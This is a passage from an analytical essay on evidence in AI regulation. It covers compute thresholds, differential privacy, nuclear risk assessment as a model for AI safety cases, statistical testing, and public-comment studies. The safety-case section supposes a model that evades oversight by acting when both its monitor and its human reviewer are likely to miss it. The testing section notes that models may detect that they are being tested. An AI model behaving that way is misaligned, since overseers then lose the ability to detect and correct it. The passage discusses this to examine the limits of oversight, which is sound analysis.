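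Developers can also calculate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reached. In another of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips came to 6.5 × 10²³ operations, which implies that the chips ran at about half their advertised peak speed.

Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is more than the gap between the two models in the table. A developer near the threshold could therefore pick the more convenient method. They propose requiring both estimates and using their geometric mean, √(*a* × *b*). If one method gave 9 × 10²⁴ and the other 1.26 × 10²⁵, the mean would be just under 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

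*N* is also easy to get wrong, because it should include only the parameters a model uses for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. With 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Counting every parameter would give almost 6 × 10²⁵ and move the model from well below the EU's threshold to well above it.

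*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) collects figures for four well-known models. Epoch AI estimated the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the developers reported the other two.

| Model | Training operations | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? | Above 10²⁶ (California)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
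| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

If the estimate is right, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, would not have counted as a frontier model under the law California passed a month later.

### What the count misses

Scaling laws predict a model's average error on text, but regulators want to know how dangerous the model is. Getting from one to the other requires inferring capabilities from error and risk from capabilities, and both inferences are weak. Erben and colleagues say that computation correlates only weakly with performance averaged over many tasks and doesn't reliably predict performance on any single task. They also say that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk is poorly understood.

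Better methods also let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that once took 10²⁵ operations takes about 3.7 × 10²³ after three years, so a model far below the EU's threshold can do what once required a model above it. Efficiency can improve faster for particular skills. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80 per cent on a standard test of school mathematics. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score rose from 45 to 68 per cent after further training that used about 2 per cent of the original computation.

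The most awkward objection concerns computation by developers and users after the main training run. Some of this is further training, which both the EU and California count. DeepSeek used roughly 20 per cent of the computation for its reasoning model R1 in this later phase, and the gains were disproportionately large. But neither the EU nor California counts inference, the computation a model uses to answer a question. A model can generate a long chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers straight away may need only 10²⁴ in one that uses inference this way. These figures are illustrative, but even a much smaller reduction could bring a model under either threshold.

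The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) objects that a threshold on computing operations isn't technologically neutral and may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. Erben and colleagues are much more favorable to thresholds, but they worry that developers may avoid promising techniques that use a lot of computation, or design their training so that less of it counts toward the threshold.

Regulators also have to trust the developer's figure. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to check that reported computation is accurate or that a developer has declared every training run. Reuel and colleagues list verifying computing workloads among the open problems of their field. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates the cost of the hardware needed to evade a threshold by spreading training across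 many clusters, each too small for any registration scheme proposed so far. The estimate is about $31 million for 10²⁵ operations and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶. A well-known company selling a model in Europe would have to hide much more than its hardware, so the $31 million figure probably matters most for developers who never planned to comply.

Defenders of thresholds concede most of this. Erben and colleagues argue that computation is still the best proxy available before a model is released. Developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can in principle check it without seeing trade secrets, and it rises with cost, so the burden falls on the richest companies. Companies have also tended to spend efficiency gains on bigger training runs, which keeps the most capable models among the largest. Lennart Heim, a coauthor, made the general case a year earlier in *Training Compute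 Thresholds* (2024).

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so almost everyone else avoids the paperwork. Even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, says a limit based on capabilities would be preferable. But no one can measure a system's capabilities until it has been built.

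These replies are convincing for a threshold that decides which models regulators examine more closely, but weak for one that exempts every model below it. The EU's threshold is closer to the first kind, because Article 51 of the AI Act also lets the Commission classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 defines frontier models by computation alone, so the objections are stronger there.

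People who accept thresholds still disagree about whether to raise or lower them. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower them, while a regulator with few staff has a reason to raise them. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶, with reviews twice a year, so that the AI Office could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Judging by the estimate for GPT-5, 10²⁶ might have been too high even when they proposed it.

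The Commission hasn't taken the advice. In late 2026 the EU's threshold is still 10²⁵, and the Act allows updates but gives no formula for them. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that summer postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but left those for general-purpose models on schedule. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. California's threshold has applied since January. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025, so the United States has no federal equivalent.

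Enforcement has made checking companies' claims more urgent. In November, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they want the EU to develop the capacity to verify those claims, including those about computation.

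### A definition that can be checked

Computation is fairly easy to count but only loosely related to harm. Privacy researchers managed to define the protection itself.

The US Census Bureau must by law keep people's answers confidential, yet every table it publishes reveals a little about the people in it. Statistical agencies used to remove names and swap some records between areas, but they could not prove that this was enough. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a definition, now known as differential privacy, that lets an agency prove a limit on how much its tables reveal about any one person's answers.

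Let *D* be a dataset and *D*′ the same dataset with one person's record changed. A procedure *M* that publishes statistics with some random noise is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*)

Whatever the agency publishes, it would have been nearly as likely to publish the same thing if any one person had given different answers. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how close the two probabilities must be.

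An old survey technique satisfies the definition. Each person asked whether they have used illegal drugs tosses a coin in private. On heads they answer truthfully. On tails they toss again, and say yes for heads and no for tails. A drug user then says yes three-quarters of the time and anyone else a quarter of the time. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. A single yes is weak evidence that the person has used drugs, but the total can still be used to estimate how many people have. If 40 per cent say yes, about 30 per cent have used drugs.

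The table shows the most that an attacker could learn about one person, starting from a 50 per cent suspicion.

| ε | Largest ratio, *e*^ε | Suspicion can rise from 50% to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 19.61 | about 330 million | almost 100% |

The limit on privacy loss holds whatever else the attacker knows and however much computing power they have, a guarantee that ordinary testing could never establish. The values of ε for separate releases add up, so an agency can set a total privacy budget and divide it among its tables.

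The Census Bureau first used differential privacy in 2008, for a map of where people live and work. It later reconstructed individual records from its own 2010 census tables and said it could confirm the identities of 52 million people. (The demographer Steven Ruggles and others replied that much of the apparent success was no better than guessing.) The Bureau then chose differential privacy for the 2020 census.

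The last row of the table covers the census. After users complained that early test versions were too inaccurate for small areas, the Census Bureau settled in June 2021 on a total ε of 19.61 for the data that states use to draw electoral districts. Taken literally, this limit guarantees almost no privacy, and there is a tiny chance of exceeding it. Real protection is probably much better, because the Bureau spread the privacy budget over many tables and no real attacker is as well placed as the imaginary one in the definition. However, the definition was meant to give a guarantee that doesn't depend on such judgments.

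The Bureau had kept important details of its old swapping method secret, but it published the budget and code for the new one, so critics could calculate how the noise affected a particular town. Alabama challenged the new method in court, and judges declined to block it in 2021. The mathematics defined the budget as a number both sides could debate, but the Bureau had to decide how large it should be.

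President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told NIST, the US standards agency, to write guidance on evaluating claims of differential privacy. NIST published a draft that December and the final version in March 2025, after Trump revoked the order. The guidance explains how a claim can be true and still mislead. For example, software may protect each record separately when one person has hundreds of records, or leak data before it adds any noise. The guidance doesn't set a maximum for ε, the measure of privacy loss, and compliance is voluntary.

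AI safety has no definition like that of differential privacy for the properties people worry about most. A comparable definition of "this model won't deceive its users" would have to cover every possible input, quantify the guarantee, and come with a way of building models that provably meet it. Privacy researchers also have an easier job because they design the procedure that adds the noise and so know exactly how it works, while AI developers train a network and then try to find out what it does.

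### What a safety case borrows from nuclear engineering

People who want safety cases for AI often point to nuclear power, where a structured argument for safety can include a figure that nobody has ever observed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects the designers of a new reactor to show that core damage, in which the fuel overheats and begins to fail, should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. (Strictly speaking this is a benchmark the Commission adopted in 1990, not a limit written into its regulations.)

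Confirming the figure by observation would take about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, and all the world's power reactors together have run for only about 20,000. Engineers therefore calculate it using probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, such as losing outside electricity. For each event, they draw a tree of what happens if each safety system works or fails, and estimate the chance of each failure from records of pumps, valves and generators. They then add up the probabilities of the branches that end in core damage and work out how uncertain the total is. Official guidance covers the acceptable techniques and assumptions at each step.

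Here is a small example with invented numbers. Suppose a plant loses outside power 0.05 times a year and has two backup generators, each with a 2 per cent chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent and losing both generators damages the core, the frequency is

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000 a year

Now add a 0.1 per cent chance that a single cause, such as a flood, disables both generators at once:

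0.05 × (0.0004 + 0.001) = 0.00007, or about 1 in 14,000 a year

The shared cause contributes more than twice as much risk as the independent failures. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. Counting Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, at least five power reactors have had serious core damage in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. Those were older designs, so this record doesn't refute the figures for new ones, but it is a good reason not to treat the nuclear calculation as a gold standard.

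The calculation works as well as it does for reactors because physicists understand fission and heat, and because a reactor has separate parts with known failure rates. Neural networks lack both a comparable theory and parts of that kind. Developers can draw a tree for the safeguards around a model, with branches for the model attempting something harmful, a software monitor missing it and a human reviewer missing it too. But multiplying those probabilities assumes that the failures are unrelated. A model trying to avoid detection would act when both the monitor and the reviewer were likely to miss it, so the model's behaviour would link their failures. Foundational research would have to explain when a model behaves like that before anyone could credibly estimate the combined probability.

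No AI law in the EU or California requires a safety case by that name. The EU Code of Practice comes closest, since its signatories must justify the level of risk they accept. There is also no official standard for such a justification. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, says the Commission hasn't yet asked for harmonised standards on general-purpose models.

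### Thirty thousand trials

Without a theory, a developer can still try to establish a low failure rate by brute force. If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To say with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs enough trials that a worse model would get through them cleanly less than 5 per cent of the time:

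(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

That is about 30,000 trials without a single failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000. (The calculation asks only for an upper limit. A two-sided interval like those for the hacking tests would need about 37,000 clean trials.)

A company that can automate its tests can easily run 30,000 trials, but the result is a failure rate per trial, while the nuclear benchmark is a rate per year. A model that fails once in 10,000 conversations and has a million conversations a day would fail about 100 times a day. One failure in 10,000 years at that volume would require a rate below about 3 in 10 trillion conversations, and showing that would take about 11 trillion trials without a failure. Only a few chatbot failures might be comparable to a damaged reactor, but for those, testing alone can't show a rate anywhere near the nuclear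 benchmark.

The formula also requires the 30,000 trials to be independent, and they rarely are. Testers often write a few hundred scenarios and have a language model produce variations on them. If they use 300 scenarios with 100 variations each, and the tested model either handles all the variations of a scenario or fails on all of them, they have only 300 independent trials and can say only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. In practice the results won't match perfectly across variations, so the effective number of trials will be somewhere between 300 and 30,000, but testers seldom measure it. Using the same grader for every trial causes a similar problem, because a grader that can't detect one kind of failure can miss it thousands of times.

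The trials also have to resemble real use, and they don't if the model detects that it is being tested. Attackers are a further problem because they search for prompts that work and repeat them, rather than picking prompts at random.

### Programmes still waiting

Theories have taken very different lengths of time to reach officials:

| Result | Published | Official use | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
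| Scaling laws for language models | 2020 | US reporting order, 2023 | Almost 4 years |
| Differential privacy | 2006 | Census Bureau map, 2008 | 2 years |
| | | 2020 census data, 2021 | 15 years |
| | | NIST guidance, 2025 | 19 years |
| Probabilistic risk assessment of reactors | 1975 | Core-damage benchmark, 1990 | 15 years |

Scaling laws probably entered regulation fastest because developers already tracked their computation and a lawyer could write the threshold in one sentence. By early 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had partly withdrawn its support for the 1975 reactor study, and it took the accident at Three Mile Island that March to revive interest in it.

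No provision of the AI Act, its Code of Practice or SB 53 rests on a result from agent foundations, singular learning theory, Guaranteed Safe AI or the attempt to understand networks completely. Most of this research is probably absent because it is unfinished rather than irrelevant, since regulators would have clear uses for it if it succeeded. Complete understanding of a network would let an auditor show that something dangerous is absent. Guaranteed Safe AI aims to produce the kind of number that nuclear regulators ask for. It may succeed first with narrow systems such as controllers for machinery, where engineers can write down what counts as harm. Nobody knows how to write that down for a general chatbot, so Guaranteed Safe AI may never succeed there.

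Singular learning theory is a more speculative case. Researchers can estimate its measure of complexity, λ, for real networks, but only roughly for large ones. Both the EU and California have to decide when a modified model has changed enough to need new assessments, and they currently rely largely on the developer's judgement or on crude measures such as added computation. A reliable measure of how much a network's internal structure had changed would help with that decision, but nobody has shown that λ can provide one.

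Agent foundations is harder to defend by arguing that its results need more time to reach regulation. MIRI set out its technical agenda in 2014, so the programme is younger than differential privacy was when the census data came out. But differential privacy had an official user within two years, and agent foundations still has no quantity that anyone can measure on a working model. Its founders' informal arguments, though no theorem, did help put loss of control on the list of risks that lawmakers now name. As a source of rules, the programme currently looks more irrelevant than late, though one measurable property of real systems would be enough to change that.

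## What evidence reaches regulators and how much they should require

In the United States, anyone can send evidence to a federal agency in a public comment, a written submission on a proposed rule or a policy question. Researchers submit comments, and so do companies that a proposed rule would cover.

### Notice and comment

Congress often passes a broad law and leaves an agency to write the detailed rules. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) sets out the steps the agency must follow under the Administrative Procedure Act:

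1. The agency publishes a proposed rule.
2. Anyone may comment on it, usually through regulations.gov, where most agencies post the comments they receive.
3. The agency considers the comments and responds to the significant ones.
4. It publishes the final rule.

Comments get much of their force from the agency's duty to respond to them. According to *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, courts long treated this duty as part of deciding whether a rule was arbitrary, and about a decade ago the Supreme Court described it as a procedural duty under the Act. A court may therefore strike down a rule because the agency ignored a serious technical objection, even one that didn't persuade its officials.

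Agencies also publish requests for information, which ask for views before a rule is proposed, but they have no similar duty to answer those comments. They can skip notice and comment if they have good cause. *Access Denied* (Minovi and Choiniere, 2025), a report for the advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, found that six science agencies bypassed public comment on 182 of roughly 600 final rules in the first six months of Trump's second term. That is about 30 per cent, but agencies have always skipped the procedure for some rules, so the figure is hard to judge without a comparison with earlier administrations.

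### What commenters cite

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) measured the evidence in comments on AI policy. They searched the Federal Register, where agencies announce proposed rules and requests for information, and kept 40 dockets (files on a single proposal or request) from ten agencies. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.

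The dockets received 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages. Individuals had written about 80 per cent of these. They also dropped files without readable text, documents attached to a comment, and near-identical comments from organised campaigns. This left 2,664 comments, about a fifth of the total, so the results describe fairly long comments, mostly from organisations.

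A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then extracted the citations, using separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. The researchers checked its output against 101 comments they had annotated by hand. The model found about 90 per cent of the sentences containing citations, but about 18 per cent of the sentences it returned matched nothing the researchers had marked. Errors of this size would distort the comparison only if they affected some kinds of commenter more than others.

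Longer comments contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues used a statistical model that accounts for length, as well as for differences between dockets and between organisations that comment repeatedly. The last column of this table shows each ratio multiplied by 4.01, the model's estimate of the number of citations in a business comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Citations relative to business, at equal length (95% interval) | Citations at typical length |
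| --- | --- | --- |
| University | 2.40 (1.74–3.32) | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 (1.83–2.95) | 9.3 |
| Government | 2.15 (1.29–3.59) | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 (1.33–2.08) | 6.7 |
| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 (0.48–0.79) | 2.5 |

The differences between the top four rows are not statistically significant. In the same model, the number of citations rises slightly faster than the number of words:

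citations ≈ 4.01 × *r* × (*w*/*w*₀)^1.26

Here *r* is the ratio from the table, *w* is the length of the comment and *w*₀ is the typical length. This assumes the researchers used natural logarithms, as statisticians normally do. Doubling the length multiplies the citations by 2^1.26, or about 2.4, so a company can match a typical university comment by writing twice as much.

Over half of the 26,540 citations were to websites, about 20 per cent to research articles, 19 per cent to government documents and 6 per cent to legal sources. University commenters cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues give this ratio as 7.84 in their text and 8.16 in a chart. The coefficients in their appendix match the text (*e*^(0.348 + 1.711) ≈ 7.84), but the appendix model lists 26 dockets while the study describes 40, which is another reason not to rely on the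 decimals.

Trade associations cited legal sources over three times as often as individual firms did, and government documents more than twice as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms speak from experience and leave their associations to address agencies in legal terms. If so, comparing universities with firms alone understates how much evidence industry submits.

The study is also somewhat reassuring about information capture, in which regulated firms gain power by controlling what the regulator knows, because businesses did not flood the dockets with citations. But the original worry was about the volume of technical material, and a model that holds length constant removes part of that volume from the comparison. Citations are also a poor measure of the technical information a company provides, since it can describe its own systems without citing anyone. The study doesn't separate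 foundational from applied research, so it can't show which kind reaches regulators more often.

### Preprints and self-citation

AI researchers usually post papers online as preprints before peer review, and many never publish them anywhere else. Tran and colleagues recorded whether each cited article was a preprint on the day the comment citing it arrived. Of 4,451 citations to research articles, 1,867 (41.9 per cent) were to preprints. The share was similar for every kind of commenter once the researchers allowed for differences between organisations.

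Scholars who write about AI policy have also come to rely on preprints. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (2025) reports that 3 of 108 American journal publications on the subject cited a preprint in 2015, compared with 580 of 1,535 in 2024. The 2024 share, nearly 38 per cent, is of publications that cite at least one preprint, so it isn't directly comparable with the 41.9 per cent of citations.

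Regulators who refused to read preprints would miss much of the recent evidence on a technology that changes every few months. By the time of the study, 43.5 per cent of the distinct preprints in the comments had passed peer review, and some of the others were too new to have been reviewed. The series that includes *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a sensible approach. Bommasani (2025) explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the series' expert writers don't require peer review but judge a source by its originality, its impact and how openly it describes its methods and limitations. An agency official with forty comments to read and no training in machine learning would find it hard to apply these criteria.

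Commenters also cite their own work a great deal. Just over half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited their own organisation's work at least once. Of the 3,817 self-citations, 38 commenters made 2,093, or about 55 each, while the other commenters averaged a little over two. The 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

In Tran and colleagues' data, universities cited themselves in about 40 per cent of their citations to research articles, and businesses in about 16 per cent. This contradicts the researchers' statement in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often. Businesses' self-citations were more often to preprints, at 64 per cent compared with 39 per cent for universities. The business figure covers only 117 citations, and the researchers present it as a lead for further study.

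Self-citation isn't necessarily suspicious, because the person who ran an experiment is often the best person to explain it, and a small field may have no other source. An agency should worry more when one organisation's unreviewed work is the only evidence for a point that the rule depends on.

### Whether comments change rules

Tran and colleagues measured the evidence that commenters supplied but not whether it influenced regulators. Many of the dockets never led to a regulation, so those had no outcome to compare the comments with.

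Research on other subjects suggests that an agency can acknowledge a comment without acting on it. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes organised interests submitting massive comments that appear designed for "packing the record" before litigation.

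The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* gives a somewhat higher estimate of responsiveness for rules with large economic effects, finding that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when a comment only asked for clearer wording, and much less often when it asked for a change of substance. A change that follows a comment may have had another cause. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) matched 70,075 comments to particular obligations in 36 rulemakings by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Rulemakings that attracted more engagement had more revisions, but within a single rulemaking there was no clear link between the obligations people commented on and the ones the agency revised.

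Good evidence seems to help slightly. In a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, also cited by Tran and colleagues, respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) found that the Securities and Exchange Commission responded more to higher-quality comments, but no more to powerful members of Congress than to other members. An AI safety researcher with a useful result probably has reason to submit it, but not to expect it to change the rule.

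### Advocates and honest brokers

The title of the public-comment study comes from Roger Pielke, a political scientist who distinguished the roles experts can take when a decision involves uncertain facts and conflicting values. An issue advocate supports a particular policy and presents evidence that narrows the choice towards it. An honest broker presents evidence that widens the choice, or at least clarifies the options. Pielke also describes a science arbiter, who answers factual questions without taking a position on policy.

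Suppose a researcher finds that a model can complete a simulated attack on a company's network. As an advocate, she might use the result to argue for mandatory audits. As a science arbiter, she would tell the agency how often the attack succeeded and under what conditions. As an honest broker, she would explain what the result implies for audits, incident reporting, better network defences and leaving the law as it is, including the options she dislikes.

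Few experts on language models know much about audit law or the cost of network security, so a committee can usually advise officials better than one person can. Advocacy is respectable if the advocate is open about it. But when a researcher presents a policy preference as though the science had settled it, officials can't tell which part of her advice depends on her expertise.

Tran and colleagues classify civil society organisations as honest brokers because they cite many kinds of evidence, and businesses as issue advocates because they cite little. This seems wrong, because a campaign group can cite fifty varied sources that all support a ban. The researchers themselves say these groups appear to draw on "whatever sources support their position", which is close to Pielke's definition of an advocate. They also concede that their data don't record which policies a comment supports. Someone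 would have to read how a comment uses its evidence to tell whether it came from an honest broker.

### The case for waiting

In a 2021 memorandum, President Biden told agencies to base decisions on the best available science. President Trump withdrew that memorandum in 2025, then ordered agencies to rely on science that is reproducible and transparent. Everyone in the debate over AI regulation supports using evidence, but they disagree about how much a government needs before it acts and whether some rules need less than others.

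Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wants lawmakers to leave existing rules in place until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. He wrote in 2024 that discussion of this risk still rested largely on research questions and hypotheticals. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of disaster from human-level AI aren't meaningful because there is no past data to calibrate them. They advise policymakers not to act on such estimates.

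Elected officials used similar arguments against California's SB 1047. Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties, and warned of unintended effects on American competitiveness. Governor Newsom also appealed to evidence when he vetoed the bill. Jacob Helberg, then at Stanford, made a similar argument about discrimination by AI, saying there hadn't been massive evidence of it.

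Much of this is reasonable. Hacking and fraud are already illegal, whatever tools the criminal uses. A rule based on a mistaken theory of the danger can burden firms for years without making anyone safer, and officials are usually slow to repeal it. Asking about marginal risk also exposes weak claims, since a chatbot that repeats what a search engine would find adds little risk.

### Tobacco, fossil fuels and fifteen goals

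Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of evidence can stop governments from getting the evidence they need. They ask readers to guess the sources of three quotations that warn against acting too soon and are hard to tell apart. The quotations come from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, Fred Singer's 1990 argument against climate action, and Lofgren's letter about AI.

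The comparison shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that they are misusing it now. The US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in 1964, a year before the doctor testified. The tobacco industry was therefore denying strong evidence, whereas the evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe is still indirect and disputed. Fossil fuels are a better comparison because companies' internal reports anticipated severe harms while the public was told that the science was uncertain. In such cases, regulators need access to what the companies know.

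Casper and colleagues' stronger argument is that the evidence itself is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat produced threats against some users in 2023. Researchers study what they can measure, so they have made more progress against openly prejudiced statements from language models than against subtler bias. A record without disasters can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed during its tenth launch.

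They conclude that the right standard depends on the kind of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive and requiring a nutrition label is process. Poor evidence can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule that would produce better evidence. Casper and colleagues propose fifteen goals of the second kind:

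| Type | Goals |
| --- | --- |
| Institutions | A government institute to study risks and evaluate systems |
| Documents from developers | Model registration; intended uses and basic facts; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; security measures; computing resources; shutdown procedures |
| Accountability | Redacted documents for the public and full ones for the authorities; courts able to compare a defendant's documents with those of similar developers |
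| Other practices | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

As of February 2025, by their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of these and partly adopted five. The United States and the United Kingdom had each fully adopted one, the institute. California has since adopted several of them in SB 53.

Casper and colleagues want documentation to be compulsory because careful companies otherwise have a reason not to record possible defects. Lawyers warn companies that an engineer's email about such a defect can help the other side win a lawsuit. Compulsory documentation removes the option of leaving possible defects unrecorded, and it lets a court ask why one developer skipped a precaution that its competitors took.

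Casper and colleagues are too quick to treat the costs of process rules as negligible. Registering a model is cheap, but an independent assessment takes skilled people and deep access, and documents that help plaintiffs are expensive for defendants, as Casper and colleagues intend. Some people fear that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is a fair answer only for people who trust policymakers.

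### A narrower disagreement

Casper and colleagues also criticised a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen co-authors, who wanted "highly committal" policies to meet a high standard of evidence. They thought its milestones were too vague, and complained that it didn't disclose five authors' for-profit affiliations.

In July 2025, Bommasani and nineteen co-authors published more detailed proposals in *Science*, this time listing their outside interests. They asked policymakers to encourage testing before release, with testers stating who paid them and how much time and access they had. They also proposed requiring large developers to disclose more about their safety practices to both the public and governments. After release, they said, governments should collect reports of harm, as the US cybersecurity agency already does for hacking incidents.

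They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers acting in good faith. Testing a model for misuse often means getting round its safeguards, which can break the developer's terms of service and lead to a ban or legal action. About 350 researchers and advocates had asked for such protection in 2024. Another proposal was to strengthen defences that would be useful anyway, such as checks by companies that sell biological materials. (Bommasani has separately proposed that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, organise scientific consensus on policy.)

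Most of this is process regulation, though it isn't called that. Narayanan, who had argued against acting on speculative estimates of risk, co-wrote the *Science* paper. Eight of its twenty authors had also worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which preceded SB 53. So by 2025, many who asked for better evidence and many who warned against demanding it supported similar laws. They still disagreed about compute thresholds. Casper and colleagues defended them, while the *Science* paper argued that governments shouldn't rely on them absolutely.

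A little arithmetic helps explain why people can agree on disclosure while disagreeing about the danger. Suppose a rule costs *C* a year and would prevent a fraction *e* of an accident's damage *H*. If the accident has probability *p* each year, the rule is worth its cost when

*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*e* × *H*)

In an invented example, an accident would do $100 billion of damage. A reporting rule that costs $5 million a year and prevents 5 per cent of the damage is worthwhile if the accident's yearly probability, *p*, is above 0.1 per cent. A ban that costs $20 billion a year and prevents half of the damage is worthwhile only if *p* is above 40 per cent. Rejecting the reporting rule implies that *p* is unlikely to be above 0.1 per cent, so even someone who thinks nobody can estimate *p* has to judge whether that is true. The calculation leaves out what regulators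 would learn from the reports, which strengthens the case for the reporting rule, and the difficulty of repealing a bad rule, which weakens the case for both measures.

### Which research a demand for observed harm favours

If regulators literally required evidence of observed harm, they would exclude most AI safety research, both foundational and applied. A simulated attack on a network, for example, shows what a model can do but doesn't harm anyone. The research that would qualify is mostly applied work on incidents and on how people use AI products after release. Companies and universities publish little of it.

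Officials who ask for observed harm will often accept a convincing demonstration instead, which applied researchers can more easily provide. They can measure marginal risk fairly directly, for example by giving some novices a chatbot and others only a search engine, and comparing how far each group gets with a dangerous task. Theorists studying systems that don't exist yet have nothing comparable to show, so the demand for evidence favours applied research and puts agent foundations at the greatest disadvantage. Experimental foundational work is less disadvantaged. For example, scaling laws helped lawmakers justify compute thresholds before any model above those thresholds had caused a disaster.

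Regulators can demand rigorous evidence without demanding evidence of observed harm. Bommasani counts theory, like evaluations, as rigorous evidence if its methods are transparent, replicable and sound. A mathematical proof meets that standard more easily than a test that outsiders can't repeat because the model is private. Officials assessing a proof should mainly ask whether its assumptions fit the systems they regulate.

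Requiring evidence of harm before regulating can also stop people from looking for harm. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who describe how scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and how that prediction motivated people to check. Regulators can likewise use general theories about AI to work out which warning signs to look for.

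The *Science* paper suggests a way to use such predictions without acting on them immediately. Governments could agree in advance how they will respond if particular evidence appears, as they already do in some areas of economic and disaster policy. People who disagree about when the evidence will appear can still agree on the response. But the agreement is useful only if someone collects the evidence. SB 53 defines a critical incident so narrowly that California may never receive reports of the near misses that would show whether the theorists were right.

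## Advising regulators from a university

Anyone can send a US agency a public comment, but governments also choose particular experts to advise them. For AI safety, they have mostly chosen people from universities and non-profit research institutes. The arrangements differ in who chooses the experts and whether anyone has to act on their advice.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the experts | What they produce | Must anyone act on it? |
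| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's working group on frontier models | The governor chose three leaders, who brought in colleagues | A report on policy principles | No |
| Chairs of the EU Code of Practice | The European Commission's AI Office | The text of the Code | Yes, companies that sign it |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Advice, and alerts about particular models | No, but an alert can start an investigation |
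| International AI Safety Report | The British government chose the chair, and governments nominated an advisory panel | A review of the evidence | No |
| Singapore Consensus | Singapore's government and a committee of senior researchers | A list of research priorities | No |
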